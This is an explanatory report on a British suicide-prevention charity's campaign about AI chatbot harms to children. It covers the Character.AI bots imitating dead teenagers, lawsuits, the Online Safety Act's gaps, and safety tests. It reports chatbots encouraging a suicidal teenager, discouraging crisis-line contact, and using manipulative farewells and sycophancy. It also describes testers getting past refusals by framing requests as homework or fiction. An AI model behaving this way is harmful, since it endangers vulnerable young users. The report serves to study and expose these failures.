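# The Molly Rose Foundation's campaign on AI chatbot harms to young people

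## The charity and the chatbots that imitated two dead teenagers

The Molly Rose Foundation is a British charity that works to prevent suicide among people under 25. The family and friends of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, set it up after she took her own life in November 2017. Its policy work first focused on social media, but since 2024 it has also campaigned on AI chatbots, programs that use a language model to hold a conversation in text or speech. The charity argues that these products endanger young people and that the government should bring them clearly under the Online Safety Act, the UK's 2023 law on online harm. The campaign grew rapidly in October 2024, when journalists found chatbots on the platform Character.AI imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two teenagers had murdered in 2023.

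### Molly Russell's death and the inquest

The inquest, a public hearing into how Molly died, took place in September 2022, almost five years after her death. To find out what she had seen online, the coroner, Andrew Walker, sent formal requests for records to five technology companies after police recovered data from her devices in 2019. The Molly Rose Foundation later described the results in evidence to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The court received about 16,300 items that Molly had engaged with on Instagram in her last six months, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She appears to have viewed suicidal material on 84 of those 183 days. The family's lawyers estimated that Instagram's owner, Meta, had disclosed only 5 to 10% of what she saw there, so she may have seen much more such material. Pinterest also emailed her suggestions for more posts about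 depression, and one of these emails arrived after she had died.

According to STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'*, Meta's witness, Elizabeth Lagone, said she believed that posts the family thought encouraged suicide were safe. But Pinterest's witness, Judson Hoffman, accepted that his site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Both companies admitted that she had seen content that broke their rules at the time.

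Walker concluded that what Molly viewed on social media had probably worsened her existing depression and had "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way", though he did not find that social media alone caused it. He had heard the companies' own staff give evidence under oath, so the charity's case on social media has stronger evidence behind it than most claims about online harm. He also recommended that the government consider creating an independent regulator and passing laws to protect children, as the law firm Leigh Day reported in *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022).

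The charity supported him. Its response, *Senior Coroner Andrew Walker Issues His Report To Prevent Future Deaths*, urged Parliament to pass the Online Safety Bill at once and argued that the law need not be perfect because Parliament could strengthen it later. The option to strengthen the law turned out to matter for chatbots, which had hardly come up in the debate.

Ian Russell, Molly's father, was among the most outspoken campaigners for the bill. Andy Burrows, the charity's chief executive, has since spoken for it on the imitation bots and AI regulation. Russell had criticised Character.AI well before anyone reported a bot imitating his daughter. In January 2024 a Mail on Sunday reporter posed on Character.AI as a child with suicidal thoughts, and several bots replied with mockery. A Telegraph column on the investigation, *Vicious AI chatbots reach a new, merciless low* (2024), quoted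 Russell calling the service "an appalling example" of AI released to young people without basic steps to find and reduce the risks.

### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Most of its duties fall on companies that run user-to-user services, where one user can encounter content that another made, shared or uploaded, or search services, which let people search more than one website or database. Each company must write a risk assessment of the harms its users are likely to encounter, take proportionate measures against those harms, and give users an easy way to report illegal posts and material harmful to children. Ofcom writes the codes of practice that set out specific measures for meeting these duties, supervises the companies, and can fine those that fail to comply. The duties took effect in stages, and Ofcom could not yet enforce them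 when the imitation bots came to light. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), which the bots helped to prompt, gave December 2024 as the start of the first duties and mid-March 2025 as the deadline for the first risk assessments.

### How Character.AI made imitation easy

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI as a place to talk to invented personalities. Users make most of these "characters" and publish them for others to chat with. The service had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, and over half were 24 or younger, according to figures that Lee and Joseph (2026) cite in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*.

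To make a character, the creator picks a name, uploads a picture, and writes a short description and a greeting. The greeting is the bot's opening message and also guides the language model's replies. The creator can also add a longer description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000, which has room for a whole biography and manner of speech. Lee and Joseph collected around 3 million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025, a period that includes the October incident. Only 33% of the bots had the longer description and only 4% had a definition, so for most bots the creator wrote a few lines and the model generated the rest.

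This is why imitating a real person was so easy. Without recordings, letters or any knowledge of how the person talked, a creator can use just a name and a photograph from a news report. Both are easy to find when national newspapers have covered a teenager's death. The research firm Graphika found in *Character Flaws* that people with no technical knowledge can release a persona on such platforms within minutes.

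Imitation was also the site's purpose. Lee and Joseph linked about one in four characters to a particular fandom, such as a book, game or television series, and consider this a conservative count. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh Government's education site, lists both real and fictional people as possible models for characters. Yet the company's terms of service forbade users to "impersonate any person or entity". Applied literally, that rule would have banned much of what the site hosted, so moderators had to decide which imitations counted as breaches.

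### What the journalists found in October 2024

The Telegraph found the bots first, and other outlets reported on them at the end of the month. One had Molly's photograph and a slightly misspelt version of her name. Mickey Carroll of Sky News reported in *'A gut punch'* (2024) that it introduced itself to users as an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". Users had also made bots of Brianna Ghey and of her mother, Esther, who is alive and campaigns on online safety. IBTimes UK's *Digital Clones Of Deceased Teenagers Molly Russell And Brianna Ghey*, a second-hand account of the Telegraph's findings, says the Brianna bot posed as a guide for transgender teenagers.

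It is unclear how many people talked to the chatbots. Neither Carroll nor the BBC, in *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*, said how many bots or chats there were, though their reports suggest at least three bots, one each for Molly, Brianna and Esther Ghey. The median character in Lee and Joseph's sample had 373 interactions, but these bots could have had far more or far fewer.

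The company had a rule against impersonation and staff to enforce it. It told Sky News that it moderated characters "both proactively and in response to user reports", using industry-standard and custom blocklists, which are lists of forbidden words or names that software checks new entries against. The Boar (2024), a student newspaper, attributed the failure to small changes in the spelling of each girl's name, which got the bots past the filters even though the girls' faces appeared unaltered. If so, the filters were matching text, and the company had no effective check on the pictures.

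Misspelling cannot be the whole explanation, though. Earlier in October 2024 the company had removed a bot of Jennifer Ann Crecente, an American murdered in 2006, which a user had created without her family's consent; the AI Incident Database's *Character.ai* page lists the case. In March 2025 lawyers for a mother who was already suing the company over her son's death ran a simple search on the app and found several bots of him, with his picture and real name, Beatrice Nolan of Fortune reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (2025). The company therefore had reason to know his name. Character.AI told Nolan that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it was constantly adding to its blocklist. Such a list catches a name only after someone thinks to add it, and in all of these cases the prompt came from a journalist, a relative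 or a lawyer.

### The responses, and two different wrongs

The charity called the bots "sickening" and "an utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". Burrows spoke of "further heartache to everyone who knew and loved Molly" and said that "stronger regulation of both AI and user-generated platforms cannot come soon enough". Esther Ghey told the Telegraph that the episode was another example of how "manipulative and dangerous" the online world could be, and called on those in power to protect children from it. The NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, accused the company of pursuing growth and profit at the expense of safety. Richard Collard, who works on online safety policy at the NSPCC, described a failure of "basic moderation", and the NSPCC asked the government to introduce the AI safety regulation that the government had promised.

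Character.AI responded that users had made the characters and that it had deleted them once it was told about them. It also conceded on its website that "no AI is currently perfect". The company deserves credit for removing the bots promptly, but this does not address the complaint that they had been public until outsiders noticed them.

These reactions conflate two wrongs. By heartache, Burrows meant the insult to the dead and the pain to their families, while Esther Ghey and the NSPCC were mainly concerned about the danger to young people who talk to chatbots. The imitation bots are clear proof of the first wrong, because strangers used a dead girl's image for a chatbot that talked about her own death, and a published rule did not prevent it.

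The Molly and Brianna bots are much weaker evidence of danger to users. The BBC and Sky News reports describe no child who was harmed by the bots and quote no dangerous advice from them. Harm is plausible, because a bot that offers expertise on the last years of a girl who took her own life is unsuitable for a teenager in distress, and Character.AI relied on users to enter their own date of birth. The failed moderation makes harm more plausible. But evidence of actual danger has to come from elsewhere, and one such case was available in October 2024.

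### The Sewell Setzer lawsuit

About a week before the bots were found, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued Character.AI in a federal court in Orlando. Her son Sewell Setzer III had taken his own life in February 2024, aged 14, after months of intense conversation with a bot modelled on the Game of Thrones character Daenerys Targaryen. Chat transcripts in the court filings show that he discussed suicide with the bot. In their last exchange he wrote that he was "coming home", and the bot encouraged him to do so. Garcia alleged negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She claimed that the company had knowingly designed its product to appeal to minors and exploit them, and that it had not referred her son for help. She also sued Google, alleging that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology there. Google has said it had no part in developing Character.AI's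 products.

The suit directly concerns the danger to users, not the imitation of dead people. The bot was playing a fictional queen, the kind of role-play the site existed to offer. Perfect enforcement of the ban on impersonation would have spared the Russell and Ghey families but made no difference to Setzer. For a campaign about children's safety, the more serious question was therefore how a chatbot behaves with a vulnerable child, whoever it pretends to be.

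In May 2025 the judge in the case rejected arguments that chatbots have free-speech rights, according to OECD's *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025). Character.AI told the BBC that November that it denied the allegations. In 2026 the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, as Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The settlements involved no finding about whether chatbots caused a death, whereas Molly Russell's inquest did make such a finding about social media.

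Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism's reporters tested Character.AI and found many bots devoted to suicide. Some claimed skill in prevention yet drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line, as Harrison Dupré recalled in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). These tests by adults show that such bots were available on a platform the company described as safe from the age of 13, but not how often a child would encounter one or what effect it would have.

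### What became of Character.AI

In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters but still let them use "Stories", guided narratives in which the user's choices move the plot along. The Welsh Government's guide, which described the ban as still in progress, warned that the site did not verify ages and that a child could easily enter a false one.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure that lets a company keep trading under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".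 Lawsuits and regulators evidently played a part, but so did the expense of running the service. Neither statement attributes the bankruptcy to the British campaign.

In November, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale because of the chat histories involved, saying that 2.1 million of the company's American accounts belonged to minors. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which is backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the new owner will keep the platform running and will not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. The bankruptcy court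 must still approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

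## Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but designed it for social media and search engines. The Act has no separate category for chatbots, so whether it covers one depends on what else the service lets people do. Two products that run the same language model can therefore have different legal duties.

### The three routes into the Act

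A chatbot can fall under the *Online Safety Act 2023* as part of a user-to-user service or as a search service. Under section 3, a service is user-to-user if it has a function that lets users share content, even if nobody shares anything, and it can be a search service if it includes a search engine. Both kinds must have links with the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of users there, so a foreign company can owe the same duties as a British one.

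Finally, the Act covers services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. They must use "highly effective age assurance" to keep children from accessing this material, and Ofcom applies the rule to chatbots that can generate it. A company whose service fits several categories must meet the duties of each, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

The regulator, Ofcom, explained in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that meets all three of these conditions: it lets people interact only with the bot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A company could therefore take a chatbot out of the Act's scope by removing its sharing features and web search, without making any of its replies safer.

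Even when a service falls under the Act, some of what its chatbot produces may not. Ofcom (2026) said in a statement on 3 February that the duties on illegal content and children's safety apply only to AI output that users share with each other or encounter in or through search results. These duties do not apply to a private exchange with a bot that involves neither sharing nor search.

### Four chatbots under the tests

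Character.AI users can make personas for other users to talk to. Ofcom says that a site where users make chatbots for each other is a user-to-user service, and that anything those bots write is user-generated content. A persona's name, picture and greeting easily count as user-generated content, since a user supplied them and other users can see them.

The bot's replies are harder to classify. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the Act counts content as a user's own when the user generates it with an automated tool. On that basis, the replies count as content from the persona's creator, and the person chatting is the other user who encounters them. But Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, calls Ofcom's position "questionable" in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026). Rei-Anderson argues that text that stays in one person's chat with a bot would probably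 not qualify, because other users cannot encounter it. If that is right, the Act applied to the page that imitated Molly Russell but not to anything the bot said in a private conversation.

The Act applies differently to Meta's own assistant inside Instagram. Instagram is a user-to-user service, but the assistant belongs to Meta and no user made it. Taylor Wessing takes the view that the output of accounts a company controls is not user-generated content, so the duty to act on harmful content does not cover it. A reply in a private chat with the assistant is therefore not user-generated content, but it becomes so if a teenager posts it for friends to see.

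A general assistant that searches the web, such as ChatGPT with its search function, probably counts as a search service. Ofcom gives the example of a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. Lawyers disagree about how much of the answer counts as search results. Taylor Wessing notes that the definition is not limited to copies of other people's material, so it could include a summary written by the model. Rei-Anderson would include only what the search finds, and doubts that even this counts when the chatbot runs the search on the user's behalf, because the Act refers to a search request "made by the user". On either view, an answer the model produces without searching does not count as search results, so one conversation could contain both kinds of reply.

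The last case is a companion app such as Replika, where the user talks only to the bot. Taylor Wessing compares it to a game in which players never meet each other and concludes that it is not a user-to-user service. CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) also suggests that such apps may be outside the law. The Act can still cover a companion app if it provides pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks* reports that Ofcom has investigated Novi on this basis, over the age checks on its companion chatbot. But the pornography rules require little beyond those checks, so the apps that aim for the closest relationship with their users can have the fewest obligations. The rules put no duty on the company over what its bot tells a user who is thinking about suicide.

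### Ofcom's open letter and the problem of intent

Ofcom first set out most of this reasoning in its open letter of 8 November 2024, about a week after it learned of the imitation bots. It told companies to start preparing before the duties took effect and listed measures from its draft codes that would help, including a named person accountable for compliance, well-trained moderators who could remove illegal posts quickly, and an easy-to-use complaints process. Taylor Wessing considers the takedown and complaints measures "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots because Ofcom did not design them with chatbots in mind.

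The Molly Rose Foundation welcomed the letter as a "clear signal" to the industry, but asked whether something a bot had written could count as illegal content. Ofcom had said that the Act would treat AI content the same way as human content. But the Act defines illegal content in terms of criminal offences, and nearly all of the relevant offences depend on what a person did and thought.

Under section 192 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no grounds to infer a defence. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the company still needs somebody whose state of mind it can assess. For content from a bot, it must consider the person who controls the bot or, if it does not know who that is, the person it may assume to be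 in control.

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) states that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". It describes a bot as software that a person has programmed for a specific or predefined task, and gives the example of an account that posts weather forecasts. With bots this simple, such as an account programmed to send out threats, the programmer's intent is easy to infer from the messages.

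A language model generates its replies, and often nobody has chosen the words. Suppose a Character.AI persona encourages a suicidal teenager to end their life. The offence of encouraging suicide requires an intention to encourage it. The persona's creator may have written only three lines about a fictional queen and never thought about suicide. The teenager is the victim, and the company that trained and runs the model probably did not want this reply either. Unless one of them had the necessary intent, the reply is not illegal content, and the company has no duty under the illegal content rules to remove it. The reply would be illegal content if the creator had instructed the persona to push users towards suicide.

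Jonathan Hall KC, who reviews terrorism legislation for the government, ran into the same problem before Ofcom wrote its letter. He posed as an ordinary user of Character.AI, and one bot glorified Islamic State to him. "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences," he wrote afterwards, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. According to Silicon Scotland, he said the Act had not allowed for material that chatbots generate themselves, as opposed to "pre-scripted responses".

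Intent is less of a problem for some kinds of content. Under Ofcom's guidance, child sexual abuse images remain illegal content whoever reposts them. The separate duties to protect children from harmful material, including content that promotes suicide or self-harm, depend on the content's effect on children, not on anyone's intent. These duties are the more promising part of the Act for a suicide-prevention charity, but they still apply only to user-generated content and search content, so they do not help a child who is chatting one-to-one with a companion app.

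### The charge of confusion in April 2025

The following spring, Burrows called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused" (The Independent, *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns*). The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. Burrows said Ofcom had "repeatedly declined" to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties. If the Act had loopholes, he said, Ofcom should explain how to close them.

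The same day, Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, told the Commons science committee that the legal position on some of the technology was "not entirely clear". He thought the Act covered character services in some circumstances but not all, and that it probably did not cover merely chatting with a chatbot. He offered to work with the government and Parliament to improve the law.

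Bunting had in effect conceded the point about loopholes. The uncertainty comes from the Act, which Ofcom cannot rewrite, so it is unfair to blame the regulator for all of it. Burrows's complaint about Ofcom's silence was more justified. The open letter had listed the ways a chatbot could fall under the Act without warning that many chatbots would not, and Ofcom did not publish its description of the chatbots the Act leaves out until eight months after his complaint.

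### The complaint about Meta

The charity's next complaint, in September 2025, was about a service that the Act already covered. Reuters had reported on Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, which the Molly Rose Foundation said allowed the bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesperson admitted that the company had considered the guidelines appropriate but now recognised them as a mistake. Meta announced interim changes, and media reports suggested that it would stop training its bots to engage with teenagers on suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romantic and sexual subjects.

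Burrows wrote to Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, on 5 September (Molly Rose Foundation, *Meta's AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act*, 2025). He wrote that Section 11 of the Act required Meta to complete a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to children by 24 July, yet the guidelines had apparently stayed in force for several weeks after that. He argued that a proper assessment would have found a danger that Meta was now rushing to remove, and asked Ofcom to consider a formal investigation. He also noted that none of the more than 40 investigations Ofcom had opened concerned a large service, though he accepted that there might be good operational reasons for this.

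This is a persuasive account of how Meta behaved, because the company changed its rules after a news story, and a risk assessment is meant to find such problems first. The legal case is less secure. Taylor Wessing reads the risks that a user-to-user service must assess as those from user-generated content, and what Meta's own bot says in a private chat is not user-generated. The charity's letter did not address this difficulty, which became harder to avoid when Ofcom's statement of February 2026 confirmed that the children's safety duties do not cover one-to-one chatbot output of this kind.

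Meta's public response did not answer the complaint either. De Wolfe's *Molly Rose Foundation flags Meta's 'astounding' failure to protect children* printed the company's statement beside the letter. The statement described Instagram's Teen Accounts, which limit who can message teenagers and what sensitive content they see, but did not mention chatbots.

Ofcom had issued no penalty to Meta over its children's risk assessment duty by 11 February 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It refused to release information from Meta's assessments because the law bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business through its regulatory work. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Meta had considered its chatbots, and the charity had to infer from the company's later conduct that it had not. Ofcom may still have examined the matter without issuing a penalty. In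 2025 it reviewed 104 risk assessments from large and small services and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, after which all 11 sent revised versions or further information. In its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), published that December, the Molly Rose Foundation nevertheless wrote that Ofcom seemed "unable or unwilling" to grasp the threat posed by suicide offences.

### Grok and the limits of Ofcom's powers

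Ofcom did open an investigation into a very large platform, Elon Musk's social network X, in January 2026. People were using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and were sharing them on X, which caused a scandal. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and began the formal investigation a week later. It wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risk of such images spreading, reduced that risk, and removed illegal images quickly.

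Grok is also available as a separate service, and on 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by this standalone version. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet generally falls under the Act only if it is pornographic or if other users of the chatbot can see it. Ofcom could examine only whether xAI had adequate age checks on pornography. Three days later it became a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but Ofcom still had no power to investigate xAI for supplying such images through standalone Grok.

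Rei-Anderson argues that "loophole" is too mild a word for this. Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of harmful content, and a chatbot can do harm without spreading anything. He doubts that adding chatbots to the list of services would solve the problem, because companies would still have to assess risks such as how quickly content "may be disseminated". He suggests data protection law as another route. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on the day of Ofcom's announcement.

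The case against X has been slow even though the Act clearly applies to it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reported that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, and that X had fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and made no findings on the children's duties. Nine months after opening the case, it had not reached even a provisional decision. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok had still produced sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented.

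Ofcom wants to be able to act faster. Its online safety director told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that blocking a service requires a court process that is not "particularly speedy". He suggested a new power to order a company to take interim action in urgent cases.

In response to the Grok scandal, ministers sought a power to extend the Act to illegal AI-generated content. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, said this would be "a partial solution" because the problems with chatbots also include mental health and addiction (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*).

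## The harms the charity describes and the limits it wants for under-16s

The Molly Rose Foundation makes its most detailed proposals on chatbots in *Growing up in the online world*, its May 2026 response to a government consultation. It wants to ban companies from offering chatbots to under-16s "in their current high-risk form", but to allow a safer version that meets a list of conditions. The charity presents this as a stopgap until the government commits to stronger risk assessment duties in the Online Safety Act, including a requirement to test products for safety.

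The charity calls the safer version a "walled garden", in effect a closed product for children without the features it considers dangerous. It does not want to exclude children from chatbots altogether, because it accepts that chatbots could benefit them, particularly if companies design them for that age group. It says little about what those benefits are. Its chapter on how children benefit from being online covers friendship, learning and mental health, but cites studies of social media, online communities and internet use in general.

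### What children use chatbots for

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026 and published the results in November as *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Among children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives that figure for ages 11 to 17 only. Among children who use chatbots, about a third use them every day, 53% use them for schoolwork, and 9% use them for company or someone to talk to.

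The charity's choice of figures suggests more emotional reliance than this. It reports that 41% of UK teenagers think people their age rely heavily on AI for emotional support, but this measures their impression of others. A better figure from the same survey, by the UK Safer Internet Centre, is that 14% use AI to discuss things they feel unable to raise with anyone else. The charity also cites a finding from the online safety organisation Internet Matters that 26% of vulnerable children would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person, but it does not explain how the survey defined "vulnerable" or how many such children took part.

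The best data on young people asking chatbots for mental health advice are American. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those who had asked, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody that they had asked. The share of under-16s who ask is probably lower, because the odds of asking were 3.65 times as high among those aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14. The high helpfulness ratings may not mean the advice was good, since people would also rate a chatbot highly if it told them what they wanted to hear.

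### Agreement and imitation of friendship

The charity first blames that tendency to agree, known as sycophancy. A child who says nobody would miss them needs to hear disagreement, but a bot that matches the child's mood may confirm the thought. The charity says chatbots "consistently" respond in this way, but its evidence is thin. The paper it cites for the claim is about how companion chatbots react when users say goodbye. The charity also cites a New York Times essay by Laura Reiley, whose daughter confided in ChatGPT before taking her own life. It presents this as an example of what happens to teenagers, but Reiley's daughter was 29.

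Stronger evidence came out after the charity wrote its response. In July 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media assessed the AI features in Google Search. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search* reports that the features validated disordered eating and repeatedly missed signs of a child in crisis. The charity's conditions do not name sycophancy. The closest condition is a general requirement that the design prevent harm to physical or mental health, which would cover sycophancy only if safety tests included it.

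The conditions would require companies to remove anthropomorphic features, which make a chatbot seem like a person with feelings, and to limit the bot's ability to mimic friendship, relationships and empathy. The charity worries that a child may come to trust the bot as they would a friend and form a one-sided attachment to it. It relies on Nomisha Kurian, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who argues that chatbots have an "empathy gap", meaning they can sound caring but respond badly to abstract, emotional or unpredictable conversation. Children are also more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as nearly human. Kurian's conceptual article explains why children might be at greater risk, but does not measure how many come to harm.

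The condition does not define which characteristics count as anthropomorphic. Any program that converses in fluent sentences seems somewhat human, so a literal reading could rule out all chatbots. OpenAI has published a narrower standard for users under 18, which prohibits romantic language, replies that foster emotional dependence, and any suggestion that ChatGPT is conscious or has feelings. A regulator could test a product against rules like these. Common Sense Media did this with ChatGPT and found that it refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person.

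### Prompts that prolong use

The charity also objects to features that keep a child talking, which it says encourage children to spend too long on a product and trust it too much. Its main evidence is De Freitas and colleagues' *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper. (Julian De Freitas, the lead author, is not Character.AI co-founder Daniel De Freitas.) In the first study, a language model played the user on six companion apps, including Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some bots implied that the user's departure would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

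The paper also includes experiments with 3,300 American adults. As the charity reports, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. This is good evidence that the tactics work on adults, and there is no obvious reason why children would resist them better. But fourteen times was the largest effect, and people usually write very little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple can mean only a few extra messages. The experiments measured engagement, not harm to mental health.

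The charity stretches the finding when it gives "would you like me to do x?" as an example of a manipulative farewell. The phrase is closer to the routine offer of further help that assistants such as ChatGPT add to the end of many answers. The charity also cites a report that OpenAI told designers in November 2025 to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This target shows a commercial motive, but not that the company designed any particular feature to manipulate people. For signs of addiction in teenagers, the charity cites a study of Reddit posts. The study can describe the problem but not show how common it is, because people who post about their overuse of chatbots are not a representative sample.

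The matching condition would eliminate "engagement-based design features", including those that encourage further questions and interactions. This is easy to defend for companion apps that plead with users to stay, but harder to apply to a tutoring program that teaches by asking questions, or to a bot that asks a distressed child whether they are safe. The condition would need to distinguish questions that help the child from those that only prolong the session.

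### How chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts

The charity's most serious allegation is that many chatbots lack "any basic safeguarding measures" when a child discloses suicidal thoughts. The charity would require product safety tests, safeguarding checks, strict criteria for referring a child to help, and the ability to recall earlier conversations. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who pose as teenagers.

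The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, ran one of the largest such tests in August 2025. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), its researchers invented three American 13-year-olds and wrote 20 prompts for each, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol. They ran each prompt 20 times through the API, the connection software developers use, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. They could often get around a refusal by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation. The 53% figure comes from one set of deliberately difficult prompts, sent outside the app a teenager would use.

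Education Week (2025) overstated one result when it wrote that 47% of the 638 harmful responses led to a follow-up message encouraging further harmful behaviour. CCDH said that 47% contained follow-up suggestions and that only some of these encouraged the user to continue with harmful topics. OpenAI responded that it was still working to refine the chatbot, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

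CCDH, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again in October 2026. This time it used the ordinary free service, with accounts for four 13-year-olds in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada, each linked to a parent's account. It judged 41% of 120 first answers harmful. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, explains that the researchers then spent up to 20 minutes on each question that had received a safe answer, often presenting it as homework or fiction. This doubled the number of questions with a harmful answer from 49 to 98, or 82%.

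The 41% figure is more useful for judging the risk to an ordinary child, because the 82% figure depends on a user who keeps trying to defeat the safeguards. In both, an answer counted as harmful if it contained dangerous information, even alongside a warning or a crisis line, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). This is reasonable because a warning does not remove the information. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method is not applied consistently across AI products. That objection matters when comparing companies, but it does not contradict the findings about what ChatGPT wrote.

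The most thorough test of a current product is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It examines the protections of the same name, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give one in more than a quarter of those cases. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it. All the tests took place in the United States, and the organisation did not measure agreement between its scorers. It also acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new protections may not explain every difference.

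OpenAI had said its work on the product followed commitments to put teenagers' safety first and encourage real-world support. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

Given these results, the charity's phrase "any basic safeguarding measures" is too strong for ChatGPT, which has safeguards that often fail. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other signs of mental illness. It had reported a month earlier that ChatGPT's protections weakened in long conversations. The charity's demand that bots recall earlier sessions addresses this, because a child may reveal a crisis a little at a time. But a bot that remembers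 a child's troubles also seems more like a friend, which the condition on anthropomorphic design is meant to prevent.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can already alert a linked parent when a teenager appears to be at risk, but tests have produced conflicting results about what triggers an alert. Common Sense Media's testers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only on accounts that testers had used for weeks, so the organisation concluded that they depend on accumulated history. OpenAI replied that the parent's and teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had met that condition and others had not, and it stood by its conclusion.

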